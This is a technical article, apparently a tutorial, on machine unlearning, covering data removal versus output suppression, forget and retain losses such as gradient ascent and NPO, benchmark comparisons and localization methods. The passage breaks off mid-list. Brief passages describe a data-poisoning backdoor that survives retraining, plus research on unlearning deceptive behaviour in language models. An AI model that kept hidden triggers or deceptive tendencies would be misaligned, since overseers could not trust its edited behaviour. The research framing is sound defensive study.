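# Machine unlearning: removing specific outputs from a neural network while preserving the others

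## The problem and the terms needed to follow it

Machine unlearning is a field of machine learning that studies how to remove something a trained model has learned without changing the rest of its behavior. The target may be a person's private data, a copyrighted text, an outdated fact or a dangerous skill. Most research looks for ways to alter the trained model, because the obvious remedy, training a new one without the unwanted material, is far too expensive to repeat for every request when the model is large.

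Suppose a language model correctly answers questions about the birthplace of Edith Paulsen, a fictional potter from Tromsø, and she wants it to stop. The model should still describe her pottery, place Tromsø in Norway and give other people's birthplaces. The person making the change first writes two sets of examples. The *forget set* contains examples whose outputs the model should stop producing, here perhaps twenty differently worded questions about where Paulsen comes from. The *retain set* contains examples whose outputs should stay the same, such as questions about her work, Tromsø and other potters.

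Even for a request this small, it is unclear exactly what the model must forget. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France may still say that the Eiffel Tower is in the capital of France. It is similarly unclear whether the edited model may mention that Paulsen grew up north of the Arctic Circle. The two sets resolve such questions only by example, since nobody can list every sentence from which a reader could work out the city.

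A real dispute was similar to this case. The privacy group noyb, in *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can’t correct it* (2024), described a public figure whose birth date ChatGPT kept getting wrong. Fortune (2024) identified him as the privacy campaigner Max Schrems. By noyb's account, OpenAI replied that it could block the date only by blocking everything about him, so it could meet the forgetting half of the request but not the retaining half.

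### Two goals under one name

Researchers use "unlearning" both for removing the influence of training data and for suppressing an output. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) argue in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that much confusion comes from treating these as one problem.

Data removal concerns the model's history. Its standard of success is the *retrained reference*, a model that someone trains from scratch on everything except the forget data. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, wrote this standard down for a single record. Let A be the training algorithm, D the dataset and D₋ᵢ the same dataset without record i. A deletion procedure R receives the dataset, the trained model A(D) and the index i, and returns a new model. It counts as deletion if, for every dataset and every record,

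R(D, A(D), i) has the same probability distribution as A(D₋ᵢ).

The definition compares distributions because two training runs on the same data, with different random starting weights, produce different models. For data removal, the forget set is a subset of the training data, and the retain set is the rest.

Output suppression concerns what the model produces now, regardless of how the output arose. It doesn't need a retrained model as a standard for comparison, and it can apply even when there is no relevant training data to remove. For example, the false birth date in noyb's complaint may not have appeared in any training document.

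It is tempting to assume that removing the data will at least take the output away with it. It often will not, because other data can teach the same thing. Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026), in *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, explain this with a memorisation score from earlier work. For a training example with input x and label y, the score is

Pr[model gives y for x, trained with the example] − Pr[model gives y for x, trained without it].

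A photograph of a cat with the label "chair" has a high score, because a model would not predict that label without training on that photograph. An ordinary photograph of a cat scores near zero, because a model can learn to label it correctly from the other cats in the dataset. If forty web pages mention Paulsen's birthplace, each page scores near zero. Retraining the model without one of them would remove that page's data perfectly, but Paulsen would gain nothing because the model would still output "Tromsø".

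In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a language model and collected passages of 50 tokens (words or pieces of words) whose second half it could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted every exact copy of those passages from the training data and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed about 40% of the passages word for word. Stricter filtering, which also deleted partial matches, reduced this to about 1%. The exact filter had missed near-duplicates and shorter overlapping fragments, and some passages were simple patterns, such as counting, that a model can continue without having seen them. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) replicated the basic finding with a different model. Most of the 40% therefore reflects the difficulty of deciding what counts as a copy,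 which also makes it hard to build a retrained reference. Bogen and colleagues give the example of Spiderman. Deleting the copyrighted pictures leaves photographs of people in Spiderman costumes, while deleting everything to do with comics, spiders and the colours red and blue would remove far more than intended.

A network can also stop producing an output while keeping the information behind it. An image classifier ends in one output unit per class. Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Forgetting by Rewriting* that deleting the unit for "cat" brings accuracy on cats to zero but leaves every earlier layer unchanged. More generally, they prove that for any model one can construct another with identical outputs on every input, whose hidden layer also carries all the features of the original. Weights of zero connect those features to the output, so no score computed from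 outputs alone can distinguish the two models.

One of their experiments shows both failures. An attacker added doctored images to the training data of a small image classifier, so that a trigger pattern in a picture made the classifier give the label the attacker chose. The defender knew only 10% of the doctored images, and these formed the forget set. Retraining without them removed all their influence, but the attack still succeeded in 76–100% of cases because the network learned the same trigger from the other 90%. Editing a single layer of the original network cut the rate to between 1.5% and 7.8%, but the earlier layers still stored the trigger, and most of the forget set's influence remained.

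### How the word came to cover both

The term "machine unlearning" dates from 2015, when Cao and Yang used it in *Towards Making Systems Forget with Machine Unlearning* to mean undoing the effect of training data on a learning system. They wanted to address problems ranging from attacks that pollute training data to annoyances such as the news about the quiz show *Jeopardy!* that a member of their laboratory kept receiving after deleting a friend's search for it. Their method rewrites a learning algorithm so that the model depends on the data only through a few stored sums. Forgetting a record then requires only subtracting its share from each sum and recomputing the model. For a detector of malicious JavaScript, this took less than a second, while retraining took over a day.

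European law supplied much of the early motivation. Cao and Yang cited the "right to be forgotten" ruling of the European Union's highest court, under which Google had removed 171,183 links by October 2014. Article 17 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 2018, gives individuals a right to have companies erase their personal data. Bogen and colleagues note that lawyers have not settled whether this right extends to models trained on the data, though machine-learning researchers often assume it does.

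Ginart and colleagues began from a similar request. UK Biobank, which holds genetic and medical records of half a million people, had emailed one of them to say some participants no longer wanted researchers to use their data. Besides the definition above, they contributed two fast deletion methods for *k*-means, an algorithm that sorts data points into groups around average positions. One method rounds those averages to a grid, so removing a single point seldom changes the rounded values or requires recomputation. On average over six datasets, their methods made deletion more than 100 times faster. Exact deletion like this and "certified" deletion, which guarantees closeness to the retrained model, still form a separate branch of the field.

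Large language models fit these schemes badly. Their weights result from a long chain of small training steps, each depending on the last, and no short list of sums can summarise that chain. Lizzo and Heck (2026), in *Unlearning in LLMs*, observe that even partial retraining is prohibitively expensive at billions of parameters, and that methods requiring a special training procedure can't be applied to a model already in use. Researchers turned instead to training the finished model further. In 2023 Jang and colleagues reversed the usual training step to make unwanted text less likely. At about the same time, the aims of unlearning widened. Unlike a classifier, which chooses from a fixed list of labels, a generative model can produce nearly anything, and its owners wanted to control its output. According to Bogen and colleagues, most unlearning methods for generative models are now designed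 for suppression.

Researchers disagree about which goal should be called "machine unlearning". Yoon and colleagues would reserve the term for data removal and call the rest suppression, editing or alignment. In their view, a model trained to reply "I don't know" has learned to abstain, and the influence of the data may be unchanged. Triantafillou and colleagues propose nearly the reverse. They call the removal of particular examples "untraining" and use "unlearning" for removing a whole behaviour, with the forget set as only a sample of it. For Paulsen, untraining would undo the effect of the listed pages, and unlearning would match a model that was never trained on any page giving her birthplace. This distinction is different from the one between removal and suppression, because untraining and unlearning both use a retrained model as the standard and differ only in how much data is left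 out of its training.

Alkhatib, Xiao and Tay (2026), in *Risk-Aware Output Control Should be the Focus of Machine Unlearning*, would drop the retrained reference. They prefer a model that trained on a person's data but comes with a statistical guarantee that it will not reveal private facts about that person over a model that never trained on the data but may still reveal such facts. This seems right for a model that people can reach only through its answers, and Paulsen would probably agree. It is less convincing for a model whose weights are public, since anyone can inspect or retrain the layers where the information remains.

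### What there is to edit inside a transformer

Most present-day language models are transformers, a type of neural network that reads a sequence of tokens and predicts the next one. A transformer's *weights* are numbers that are set during training and then stay the same for every input. Its *activations* are numbers that it computes afresh for each input. The question about Paulsen and a question about the price of tin pass through the same weights but produce different activations. The edits discussed here change the weights, which in turn changes the activations.

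The *residual stream* is the running total that connects the layers. For each token the network keeps a vector, a list of up to several thousand activations. Each layer reads the vector, computes something from it and adds the result back. Leaving aside a rescaling step, a typical layer does this twice:

x ← x + (sum of the attention heads' outputs)
x ← x + MLP(x)

After the last layer, a final matrix turns the vector at the last token into a score for every possible next token. Each part of the network only adds its output to a running total, so every later part receives a total that includes the outputs of all the earlier ones. An edit in layer 5 can therefore change the output of layer 20.

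*Attention heads* move information between tokens. At each position, a head computes a query vector and compares it with a key vector at every position up to and including the current one. It converts these comparisons into weights that sum to one, uses them to average a third set of vectors, called values, and adds a transformed version of that average to the stream. In the unfinished sentence "Edith Paulsen's birthplace is the city of", the model predicts the next token from the vector at "of", and only attention can bring information about Paulsen to that position.

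An *MLP layer* (for multilayer perceptron) works on each position separately. In its simplest form it computes W₂σ(W₁x), where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a function that, roughly, passes positive numbers and suppresses negative ones. Each row of W₁ measures how well the vector x matches some pattern, and the layer adds the corresponding column of W₂ when the match is good. On one common account, this works like a lookup table that maps patterns, such as a person's name, to associated facts.

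A *component* is a part of the network that one can edit separately, such as an attention head, an MLP layer or a single weight matrix. A component usually does more than one job. GPT-2 small, an early model that researchers still study, has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP layers but can do far more than 156 things. Training favours any reuse that lowers the error, so a head that carries a name forward may help the model answer questions about birthplaces, list authors and address letters. Adding a matrix ΔW to a weight matrix W changes that matrix's output on any input x by ΔW·x, so the edit affects every input except those that ΔW maps to zero. Questions about Paulsen and about another Norwegian potter are likely to produce similar activations, so an edit that disturbs one answer will tend to disturb the other.

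### Three ways to check a removal

The simplest check is to give the edited model the forget-set questions, both as written and reworded, and count how often it gives the old answer. A *probe* is a small classifier trained on the model's activations to test whether they still contain the information. In a *relearning test*, researchers train the edited model a little further and measure how quickly the removed output returns.

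These checks can disagree sharply. *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive Forget Sets* (2026) trained two models out of a deceptive behaviour and, before and after the training, used probes on the residual stream to distinguish two contrasting versions of a prompt. The probes scored 0.99 before and between 0.93 and 0.99 after. This is good evidence that the models still represent the difference between the prompts, but weaker evidence that the deceptive tendency survives, because a probe meant to predict which prompts the original model would answer deceptively did little better than chance even before unlearning.

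A successful removal should not bring a probe's score to zero either. A network that was never trained on cats can still have activations that separate cats from lorries, because it was trained on dogs. Bhattacharjee and colleagues therefore train several networks without the forget data and compare their probe scores with the edited network's, layer by layer. A score well above the range for these retrained networks suggests hidden information, and a score well below it suggests that the edit destroyed more than retraining would have. Relearning needs a similar control, because any model can learn something new with enough training. In their backdoor experiment, a single training step on 120 clean images and 8 doctored ones restored the attack in the edited network. After the same step, the attack success rate was near zero in a network that had never contained the backdoor.

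## Training objectives that lower one output and hold the others

The commonest way to remove Paulsen's birthplace is to train the finished model a little further. Training lowers a *loss*, a number that measures how far the model is from what its trainer wants. Each step computes the loss's *gradient*, the direction in which a change of weights would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights a short way in the opposite direction. For unlearning the loss has two parts, which Fan, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Simplicity Prevails*, write in this general form:

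minimise over the weights: (average of ℓ_f over the forget set) + λ · (average of ℓ_r over the retain set)

Training minimizes the sum ℓ_f + λℓ_r. The forget loss ℓ_f falls as the old answer becomes less likely. The retain loss ℓ_r is usually the ordinary training loss, −log p(y|x), where p(y|x) is the probability that the model gives answer y to prompt x. It falls as the answers to be kept become more likely. The number λ sets the weight of the retain loss relative to the forget loss. At λ = 0, nothing in the objective preserves the other answers. At a very large λ, the retain loss dominates and training leaves the model almost unchanged.

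Most methods differ in their choice of ℓ_f. The main choices date from 2022 to 2024 and are still the usual baselines. For example, *TULIP* (2026) uses four of them.

### Gradient ascent and gradient difference

*Gradient ascent*, the reversed training step of Jang and colleagues, changes the sign of the ordinary training loss, so that ℓ_f = log p(y|x). This causes trouble because log p has no lower bound. It is about −2.3 when the answer's probability is 0.1 and about −23 when the probability is 10⁻¹⁰. Lowering the probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹¹ reduces the loss exactly as much as lowering it from 1 to 0.1, although no user would notice the first change.

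Since ∇log p = ∇p / p, the multiplier 1/p grows as p, the probability of the unwanted answer, falls. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, attribute most of the damage to this factor, because it gives the most weight to tokens the model has already forgotten. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, analyze a classifier with one row of weights per label. For an example with input x, the gradient of log p with respect to the unwanted label's row is (1 − p)·x. This is close to zero when p is near 1 and close to x when p is near 0, so once the label has been removed, each further step moves the weights by nearly the same amount for as long as training continues.

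This drift harms the whole model because each step also changes the score of every other input that shares anything with x. Zhang and colleagues tried the method on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model must forget some of 200 fictitious authors, each with twenty questions and answers. General performance soon dropped to zero and the model produced gibberish. On the forget set, the model briefly became more like a retrained model, but that resemblance then collapsed too. Stopping early helps, but they found no pattern in when to stop.

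To fix this, Wang and colleagues multiply each token's term by pᵅ, treated as a fixed weight. The gradient becomes pᵅ⁻¹∇p, so any α of 1 or more cancels the troublesome 1/p factor. They measured how readily a model completes an answer after seeing its beginning, on a scale from 0 to 1. When a 7-billion-weight model was trained to forget 5% of the TOFU authors, gradient ascent cut this score on the retained answers from 0.83 to 0.03, even with a retain loss. The weighted version left the retained-answer score at 0.47 and lowered the forget-set score from 0.77 to 0.005.

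*Gradient difference* adds the ordinary retain loss to gradient ascent. It usually does less harm than gradient ascent alone, but the combined objective still has no lower bound. The retain loss cannot fall below zero, while log p on the forget set can fall indefinitely, so training can always offset some lost knowledge by making a forgotten answer even less likely. It is also hard to know in advance how to weight the two terms. On MUSE, a benchmark for forgetting books and news articles, *Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) needed a weight of 0.01 on the forget term for the books and 1 for the news. When Fan and colleagues ran gradient difference on the books, the score for retained knowledge fell from 67 to 0.13.

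### Training towards a replacement answer

*Preference optimization* (PO) avoids a loss with no lower bound by training the model to give a different answer. In its simplest form, it uses ℓ_f = −log p(y′|x), where y′ is a replacement such as "I don't know". This is the ordinary training loss for a new answer, and it cannot fall below zero.

Training a model to answer "I don't know" does not directly penalize the old answer. Raising the probability of "I" as the first word lowers that of "Paulsen" only because the probabilities of all possible next tokens add up to one. If the reply does begin "Paulsen was born in", the loss does nothing to discourage the old continuation. Wang and colleagues' completion score starts the model off with this kind of opening. In their 5% test on a smaller model, Phi-1.5, the score on the forget set rose from 0.56 to 0.80. By their analysis, only the early training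 steps worked against the old answers, and later steps may even have strengthened them. The replacement can also spread too far, as Zhang and colleagues saw when models trained this way answered "I don't know" to common-sense questions.

A stronger version borrows its loss from direct preference optimization (DPO), a method for training a model to prefer one answer over another:

ℓ_f = −(1/β) · log σ( β·log[p(y′|x)/p₀(y′|x)] − β·log[p(y|x)/p₀(y|x)] )

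Here p₀ is the probability under the original model, σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ), and β controls how soon the loss levels off. The second term directly lowers the probability of the old answer. AltPO, a variant of this method, replaces "I don't know" with plausible false answers that the model generates, so the edited model might say that Paulsen comes from Bergen. That would hide her birthplace well enough, but it wouldn't help Max Schrems, because the model would only replace his false birth date with another false one.

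### How negative preference optimization slows down

*Negative preference optimization* (NPO) keeps the half of DPO that concerns the old answer and drops the replacement. Let r = p(y|x)/p₀(y|x), the answer's current probability divided by its original one. Zhang and colleagues define

ℓ_f = (2/β) · log(1 + rᵝ)

which falls to zero as r does and can go no lower. Differentiating with respect to log p gives the gradient

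[2rᵝ / (1 + rᵝ)] · ∇log p(y|x)

This is the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability has already fallen. The weights below are for β = 0.1.

| r | r⁰·¹ | Weight in NPO | Weight in gradient ascent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.01 | 0.63 | 0.77 | 1 |
| 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 1 |

The ratio r is for the whole answer, so a twenty-token reply reaches 10⁻¹⁰ when the probability of each token falls to only about a third of its original value. A larger β reduces the weight sooner. At β = 0.5, the weight is already 0.18 when r = 0.01. As β approaches zero, the weight stays near 1 and NPO becomes gradient ascent.

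Let u = −log r measure how far the answer's probability has fallen. In a rough calculation, u grows at a steady rate under gradient ascent. Under NPO, its growth rate is roughly proportional to e⁻ᵝᵘ once r is small, so u grows only like the logarithm of the number of steps. Zhang and colleagues prove a similar result for logistic regression, a simple two-label classifier. When the forget examples have little in common with each other, the weights drift from their starting point linearly under gradient ascent and logarithmically under NPO. Large language models are much more complex than logistic regression, but the experimental results are consistent with this analysis. When Zhang and colleagues had a model forget 10% of the TOFU authors, only NPO with a retain loss came statistically close to a retrained model while preserving most general performance.

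NPO still does considerable damage to retained answers. In Wang and colleagues' 5% test, it scored only 0.17 for completion on those answers, better than gradient ascent's 0.03 but well below the 0.47 of their weighted version. Fan and colleagues trace the problem to the comparison with the original model. At the first step r is 1 for every example, so every weight is 1 and NPO begins as gradient ascent. Because r measures how far an answer's probability has fallen rather than how likely the answer still is, an answer with a low probability under the original model gets the same initial weight as one with a high probability.

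Their successor, *SimNPO*, removes the original model from the formula and divides by the answer's length |y| in tokens:

ℓ_f = −(2/β) · log σ( −(β/|y|) · log p(y|x) − γ )

With the margin γ at its usual value of zero, the weight on ∇log p becomes (1/|y|) · 2qᵝ/(1 + qᵝ), where q is the geometric mean probability of a token in the answer. With β = 4.5, an answer with q = 0.9 starts with a weight of 0.77/|y| and one with q = 0.3 starts with 0.009/|y|, so the early steps almost entirely target the answers with the highest probability per token. Dividing by the length |y| gives more weight to short answers, which NPO had handled poorly. On the MUSE books, the original model scored 67 for retained knowledge. SimNPO reduced this to 48, a loss of more than a quarter, and NPO reduced it to 24.

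### Changing activations instead of answers

*Representation misdirection for unlearning* (RMU) works on the numbers inside the network. The trainer picks one layer and a random direction u, fixed for the whole run, and a length c. Write h(x) for the layer's activations on a text x and h₀(x) for the original model's activations. The two losses, averaged over the tokens of each text, are

ℓ_f = ‖h(x) − c·u‖² and ℓ_r = ‖h(x) − h₀(x)‖²

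The first term of the RMU loss pulls the activations h(x) for every forget-set text towards the same meaningless vector, c·u, so the later layers receive little usable information about the text. The second term keeps the activations for retained texts close to their original values. The gradient of the forget term with respect to the activations is 2(h(x) − c·u), which shrinks to zero as they reach the target, so this term also has a minimum. RMU needs no list of unwanted answers, which makes it practical for a broad subject such as hazardous biology, where the forget set can be a collection of scientific papers.

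Its results depend heavily on the choice of layer and c, and Wang and colleagues found that a bad choice can hinder forgetting. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (2025) describes an adaptive variant that sets the target's length for each example in proportion to the length of that example's original activations.

RMU can also lower accuracy on harmless subjects close to the one being removed. *Guardrail Baselines for Unlearning in LLMs* (2024) lists the method's original scores on multiple-choice tests. Accuracy was 31% on hazardous biology and 57% on general knowledge, but on one of the four closest harmless subjects, apparently virology, it was 26%, about what guessing would give.

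### When forget and retain examples are alike

Gradient ascent on a forget example can also worsen the model's answer to a retain example. Let g_f be the gradient of the ordinary training loss on the forget example and g_r the gradient of the same loss on the retain example. An ascent step of size η adds η·g_f to the weights, which changes the retain example's loss by about η·(g_f · g_r). If the two gradients point in similar directions, this product is positive and the retained answer gets worse.

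For a single weight matrix, one can see what makes them similar. The gradient at one token is the product of the matrix's input x and an error signal e at its output, so

g_f · g_r = (e_f · e_r) × (x_f · x_r)

Questions about Paulsen and another Norwegian potter produce similar activations, so the second factor is large. The first factor is probably large too, since both answers are Norwegian towns. Steps on the retain loss must then repair the damage just done by steps on the forget loss. For a question about Paulsen and one about the price of tin, the product is close to zero.

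The forget and retain gradients seldom conflict completely. Wang and colleagues point out that unless the two gradients are exactly parallel, some direction lowers the unwanted answer and, to a first approximation, leaves the retained ones unchanged. None of the forget losses they examined followed such a direction on its own, and all of them harmed retained answers to some extent. *Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) therefore treats the retain gradient as the main direction and adds the forget gradient only where the two do not oppose each other. Forgetting is presumably slow when they oppose each other almost everywhere.

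*Learning What to Forget* (2026) measures the conflict between forgetting and retaining for each token in an answer. It defines a token's *retain conflict* as the least possible harm to performance on the retain set when the forget loss on that token is driven to its minimum. In "Paulsen was born in Tromsø", the words "was born in" should have a high conflict because the model needs them for every other biography. Computing retain conflict exactly would take a full training run per token, so the method learns which tokens to suppress while it trains the weights.

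The choice of retain set determines which outputs close to the forgotten one are protected. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) observed that models lose knowledge outside the retain set most easily. *What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that, within the retain set, the largest losses were in examples whose activations lay closest to the forget set, and it proposes training on those examples more often. Similar wording may matter even more than similar subjects. *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) cites evidence that forgetting when the Renaissance historian Benedetto Varchi was born can disturb the answer to "When was Donald Trump born?". The retain set for removing Paulsen's birthplace should therefore include many other people's birthplaces.

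Many researchers now build retain sets from the target's neighbours. *Opt-Out* (2024), for instance, uses ten people whose Wikipedia pages and the target's link to each other. The measured benefit is modest. When *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) replaced general Wikipedia text with neighbour data, the average score on neighbouring facts rose from 0.564 to 0.584 with the ordinary retain loss, and from 0.603 to 0.616 with a retain loss based on KL divergence. KL divergence measures how far the model's probabilities for all possible next tokens have moved from the original ones, so it penalises changes that the ordinary loss would miss because that loss depends only on the correct token's probability. Wang and colleagues also found that the KL-based loss protected retained answers better.

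Increasing the weight on the retain loss can improve forgetting. Zhang and colleagues raised this weight in NPO from 0 to 5, and general performance improved throughout. On the forget set, the model grew more similar to a retrained model until the weight reached about 2, then less similar. They suggest that the retain loss preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the fact. A retrained model would likewise answer in a fluent sentence but name the wrong town.

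### Eight losses under one protocol

Papers that introduce a loss usually report that it beats the others, so a third-party comparison is more informative. *OpenUnlearning* (Dorna, Mekala and colleagues, 2025) compared eight losses, each with 27 tuning trials, on making a one-billion-weight Llama model forget 10% of the TOFU authors. It scored forgetting, general utility, and privacy, meaning how closely the model matches a retrained one when an attacker tries to tell whether it was trained on the forget set. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so one very low score pulls it down. *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) tested the same eight losses on the same task and model. IdkNLL trains the model to answer "I don't know", and IdkDPO does the same using DPO. UNDIAL trains the model towards its own earlier predictions, with the unwanted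 token made less likely.

| Loss | Forgetting | Privacy | Utility | Combined | Combined without privacy | Combined, Lee and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.73 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.09 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.15 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 | 0.69 | 0.75 |
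| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.14 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 | 0.87 | 0.69 |

Gradient difference ranks first among the eight losses when the overall score leaves out privacy, but last when privacy is included. A retrained model scores only 0.31 on forgetting, because it can still guess parts of an answer from the answer's form. A model trained with gradient difference forgets far more than that, and the excess reveals that someone has tampered with it. Without the privacy score, the retrained model would get 0.47 overall, lower than six of the eight losses.

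The two studies also disagree about NPO and AltPO, probably because they chose settings differently. Dorna and colleagues tuned each loss on forgetting and utility alone, since a developer has no retrained model to measure privacy against. Lee and colleagues included privacy when they picked the best version of each loss, and NPO's privacy score went from 0.06 to 0.88. NPO can evidently come close to the retrained model, but a developer without that model can't reliably tell when it has. Dorna and colleagues' lower figures are therefore more realistic for data removal. If the aim is only to stop an output, as Paulsen wants, the privacy score matters less, and NPO and AltPO look like better choices because they forget more than SimNPO while losing little utility. Both studies used one small model and invented biographies, so the ranking could easily change with other models or data.

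## Finding the components that produce an output

Training on a forget loss can change every weight in a model, including weights unrelated to Edith Paulsen. *Localization* means choosing a smaller set of components or weights to edit because they appear to produce the unwanted output. A simple test is to switch off one part of the network, run the model again and see whether "Tromsø" becomes less likely. Testing seven billion weights one at a time would take seven billion runs, so researchers either estimate the effect or test larger parts, such as whole attention heads.

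### Scores from gradients

The simplest estimate of a weight's effect on the loss uses g, the gradient of the loss with respect to that weight. Setting a weight θ to zero changes the loss by about −θ·g. One forward and one backward pass through the network give g for every weight, so the estimate takes very little computation. But it is accurate only for small changes, and switching off a component is often a large change.

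Wu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *DEPN*, reduced this error by taking the gradient at twenty points instead of one. They were looking for the MLP neurons that make a model leak private text, where a neuron is one entry of the vector σ(W₁x). They set a neuron whose normal value is β to β/20, 2β/20 and so on up to β. At each setting they computed the gradient of P, the probability of the private text. The neuron's score is

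(β/20) · (sum of the twenty gradients)

The sum approximates an integral, so the score is roughly how much P would fall if the neuron's activation went from β to zero. Wu and colleagues then set the highest-scoring neurons to zero.

Wu and colleagues tested this on BERT-base, a small language model from 2018 with 36,864 such neurons, after training it further on emails from the energy company Enron. Zeroing 200 neurons cut the average *exposure* of memorized phone numbers from 15.74 to 9.78. Exposure measures, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, how high the model ranks the true number among all possible numbers, so a drop of six points puts it roughly sixty times further down the list. A model that had never trained on the emails scored 1.58, which means much of the leak remained. Zeroing 200 neurons barely worsened predictions on other emails, but zeroing more worsened them noticeably.

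DEPN's score uses only the private text, so a neuron that also does useful work can rank near the top. Jia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *WAGLE*, brought the retain set into the score. They asked how much the forget loss would change if one scaled a weight slightly and the model then readjusted to keep the retain loss at its minimum. After some approximations, the answer is proportional to

S = θ·g_f − (1/γ)·g_r·g_f

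Here g_f and g_r are the weight's gradients under the forget loss and the retain loss. The product θ·g_f estimates the effect of changing the weight alone, and (1/γ)·g_r·g_f corrects for the readjustment. The constant γ stands for the curvature of the retain loss, which takes too much computation to calculate, so Jia and colleagues chose γ separately for each task. They used 10⁻⁶ for TOFU's fictitious authors and 10⁶ for toxic language. The larger value makes the correction so small that the retain set hardly affects the ranking.

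The method ranks the weights by the absolute value of S and usually trains the top 80–95%. In most of the reported tests, this worked better than training every weight. But because the method usually edits at least four fifths of the weights, it mainly identifies which ones to leave alone, and gives little reason to think that the unwanted knowledge is stored in one small part of the network.

### Why one combined score is not enough

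A score that combines forget and retain data cannot show whether a weight matters for the forget data or the retain data. Suppose three weights each have θ = 1, and let γ = 1 for simplicity.

| Weight | g_f | g_r | S | Size of S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| B | 1 | −1 | 2 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 2 | −2 | 2 |

Weight A affects only the answer about Paulsen, while B and C also affect answers that should stay the same, yet all three get the same rank and are then trained the same way. WAGLE's formula does at least give zero to a weight that affects only the retained answers, because its g_f is zero. Adding the two gradients would be worse, because a weight with g_f = 2 and g_r = 0 would score the same as one with g_f = 0 and g_r = 2. A weight with g_f = 2 and g_r = −2 would score zero despite affecting both kinds of answer.

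*CLUE* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing localization methods all return such an entangled set because the gradient of the joint loss is not a linear combination of the separate gradients. For a fixed set of weights, however, it is a linear combination of them. The difficulty is that the two gradients cannot be recovered once they have been added together. Keeping them separate avoids this problem, and at least one earlier method did so.

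That method is MemFlex, which Tian, Liang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *To Forget or Not?*. They replace the answer in a forget example with a random one and compute the gradient, repeat this five times and average the results. They do the same for the retain examples. For each module of the network they then have two gradients, G_f and G_r, and they train only the modules that meet both of these conditions:

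cos(G_f, G_r) < μ and ‖G_f‖ > σ

The cosine is 1 when the gradients point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. The thresholds μ and σ select modules that matter for forgetting and whose forget gradient points away from the retain gradient. However, MemFlex skips any module where both gradients are large and aligned, even if the unwanted fact depends on it. Such a module is a *conflict component*, which must change to remove the fact but stay the same to preserve other knowledge. Skipping these modules may be why Tian and colleagues found that MemFlex preserved retained knowledge well but removed unwanted knowledge only modestly.

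*Unlearning Bias in Language Models by Partitioning Gradients* (Yu, Jeoung and colleagues, 2023) introduced PCGU, which compares gradient directions to reduce gender bias. It uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as two sentences about a professor, one with "he" and one with "she". PCGU splits BERT's weight matrices into about 114,000 rows and computes the gradient of each pronoun's probability for each row. Rows that handle grammar should have similar gradients for both pronouns, so PCGU updates only the rows whose gradients are least similar. It ignores the gradients' size, so a row can rank high even if it hardly affects either pronoun's probability. When *Mitigating Social Biases in Language Models through Unlearning* (2024) applied PCGU to newer models, updating fewer than 20% of the weight vectors did not change the measured bias. Either the bias is spread across many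 rows or the ranking misses the rows that contribute most to it.

### Learned masks

Scoring neurons one at a time can miss those that produce the same output. If either of two neurons is enough to produce "Tromsø", switching off one changes little, and both get low scores. A learned mask avoids this by testing many neurons together.

Hou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Decoupling Memories, Muting Neurons*, multiply the output of every MLP neuron by a number m between 0 and 1. Their method, NeuMuter, freezes the model's weights and trains only these numbers, to minimize

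−(prediction loss on the forget set) + λ · (KL divergence on neighbour texts) + η · (share of neurons muted)

The forget term is the same as in gradient ascent. A second language model makes the neighbour texts by replacing some words of each forget text, which keeps the grammar but changes the facts. The KL term therefore protects neurons necessary for ordinary language, without requiring a retain set. The last term keeps the number of muted neurons small.

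After training, NeuMuter sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and selects neurons until their values add up to 5% of the total. This selects about 1% of the MLP neurons. It multiplies each selected neuron's output by its learned mask value and leaves the others at full strength. When Hou and colleagues removed 256 passages from GPT-Neo, a model with 1.3 billion weights, average accuracy on classification tasks fell by about one point. If the mask works, muting these neurons is enough to suppress the text, but muting a different set might have worked as well.

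Even one neuron can serve several purposes, so a method called PISCES looks for directions in the MLP's activations that correspond to a single concept. It uses a *sparse autoencoder*, a separate network that rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Xu, Du and colleagues point out in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2026) that the dictionary may have no direction that isolates the concept, and that PISCES doesn't cover attention weights.

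### Activation patching

Switching off a component removes everything it does. If "Tromsø" becomes less likely, the component may have carried the fact, or it may have recognized that the sentence needs a city. *Activation patching* is more selective, because it replaces the component's activation with the one from a similar prompt. As *PatchLens* (2026) describes it, this takes two prompts and three runs. For Paulsen, they could be:

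1. Run the model on the normal prompt, "Edith Paulsen's birthplace is the city of", and save its activations. The score for "Tromsø" is 4 higher than the score for "Bergen".
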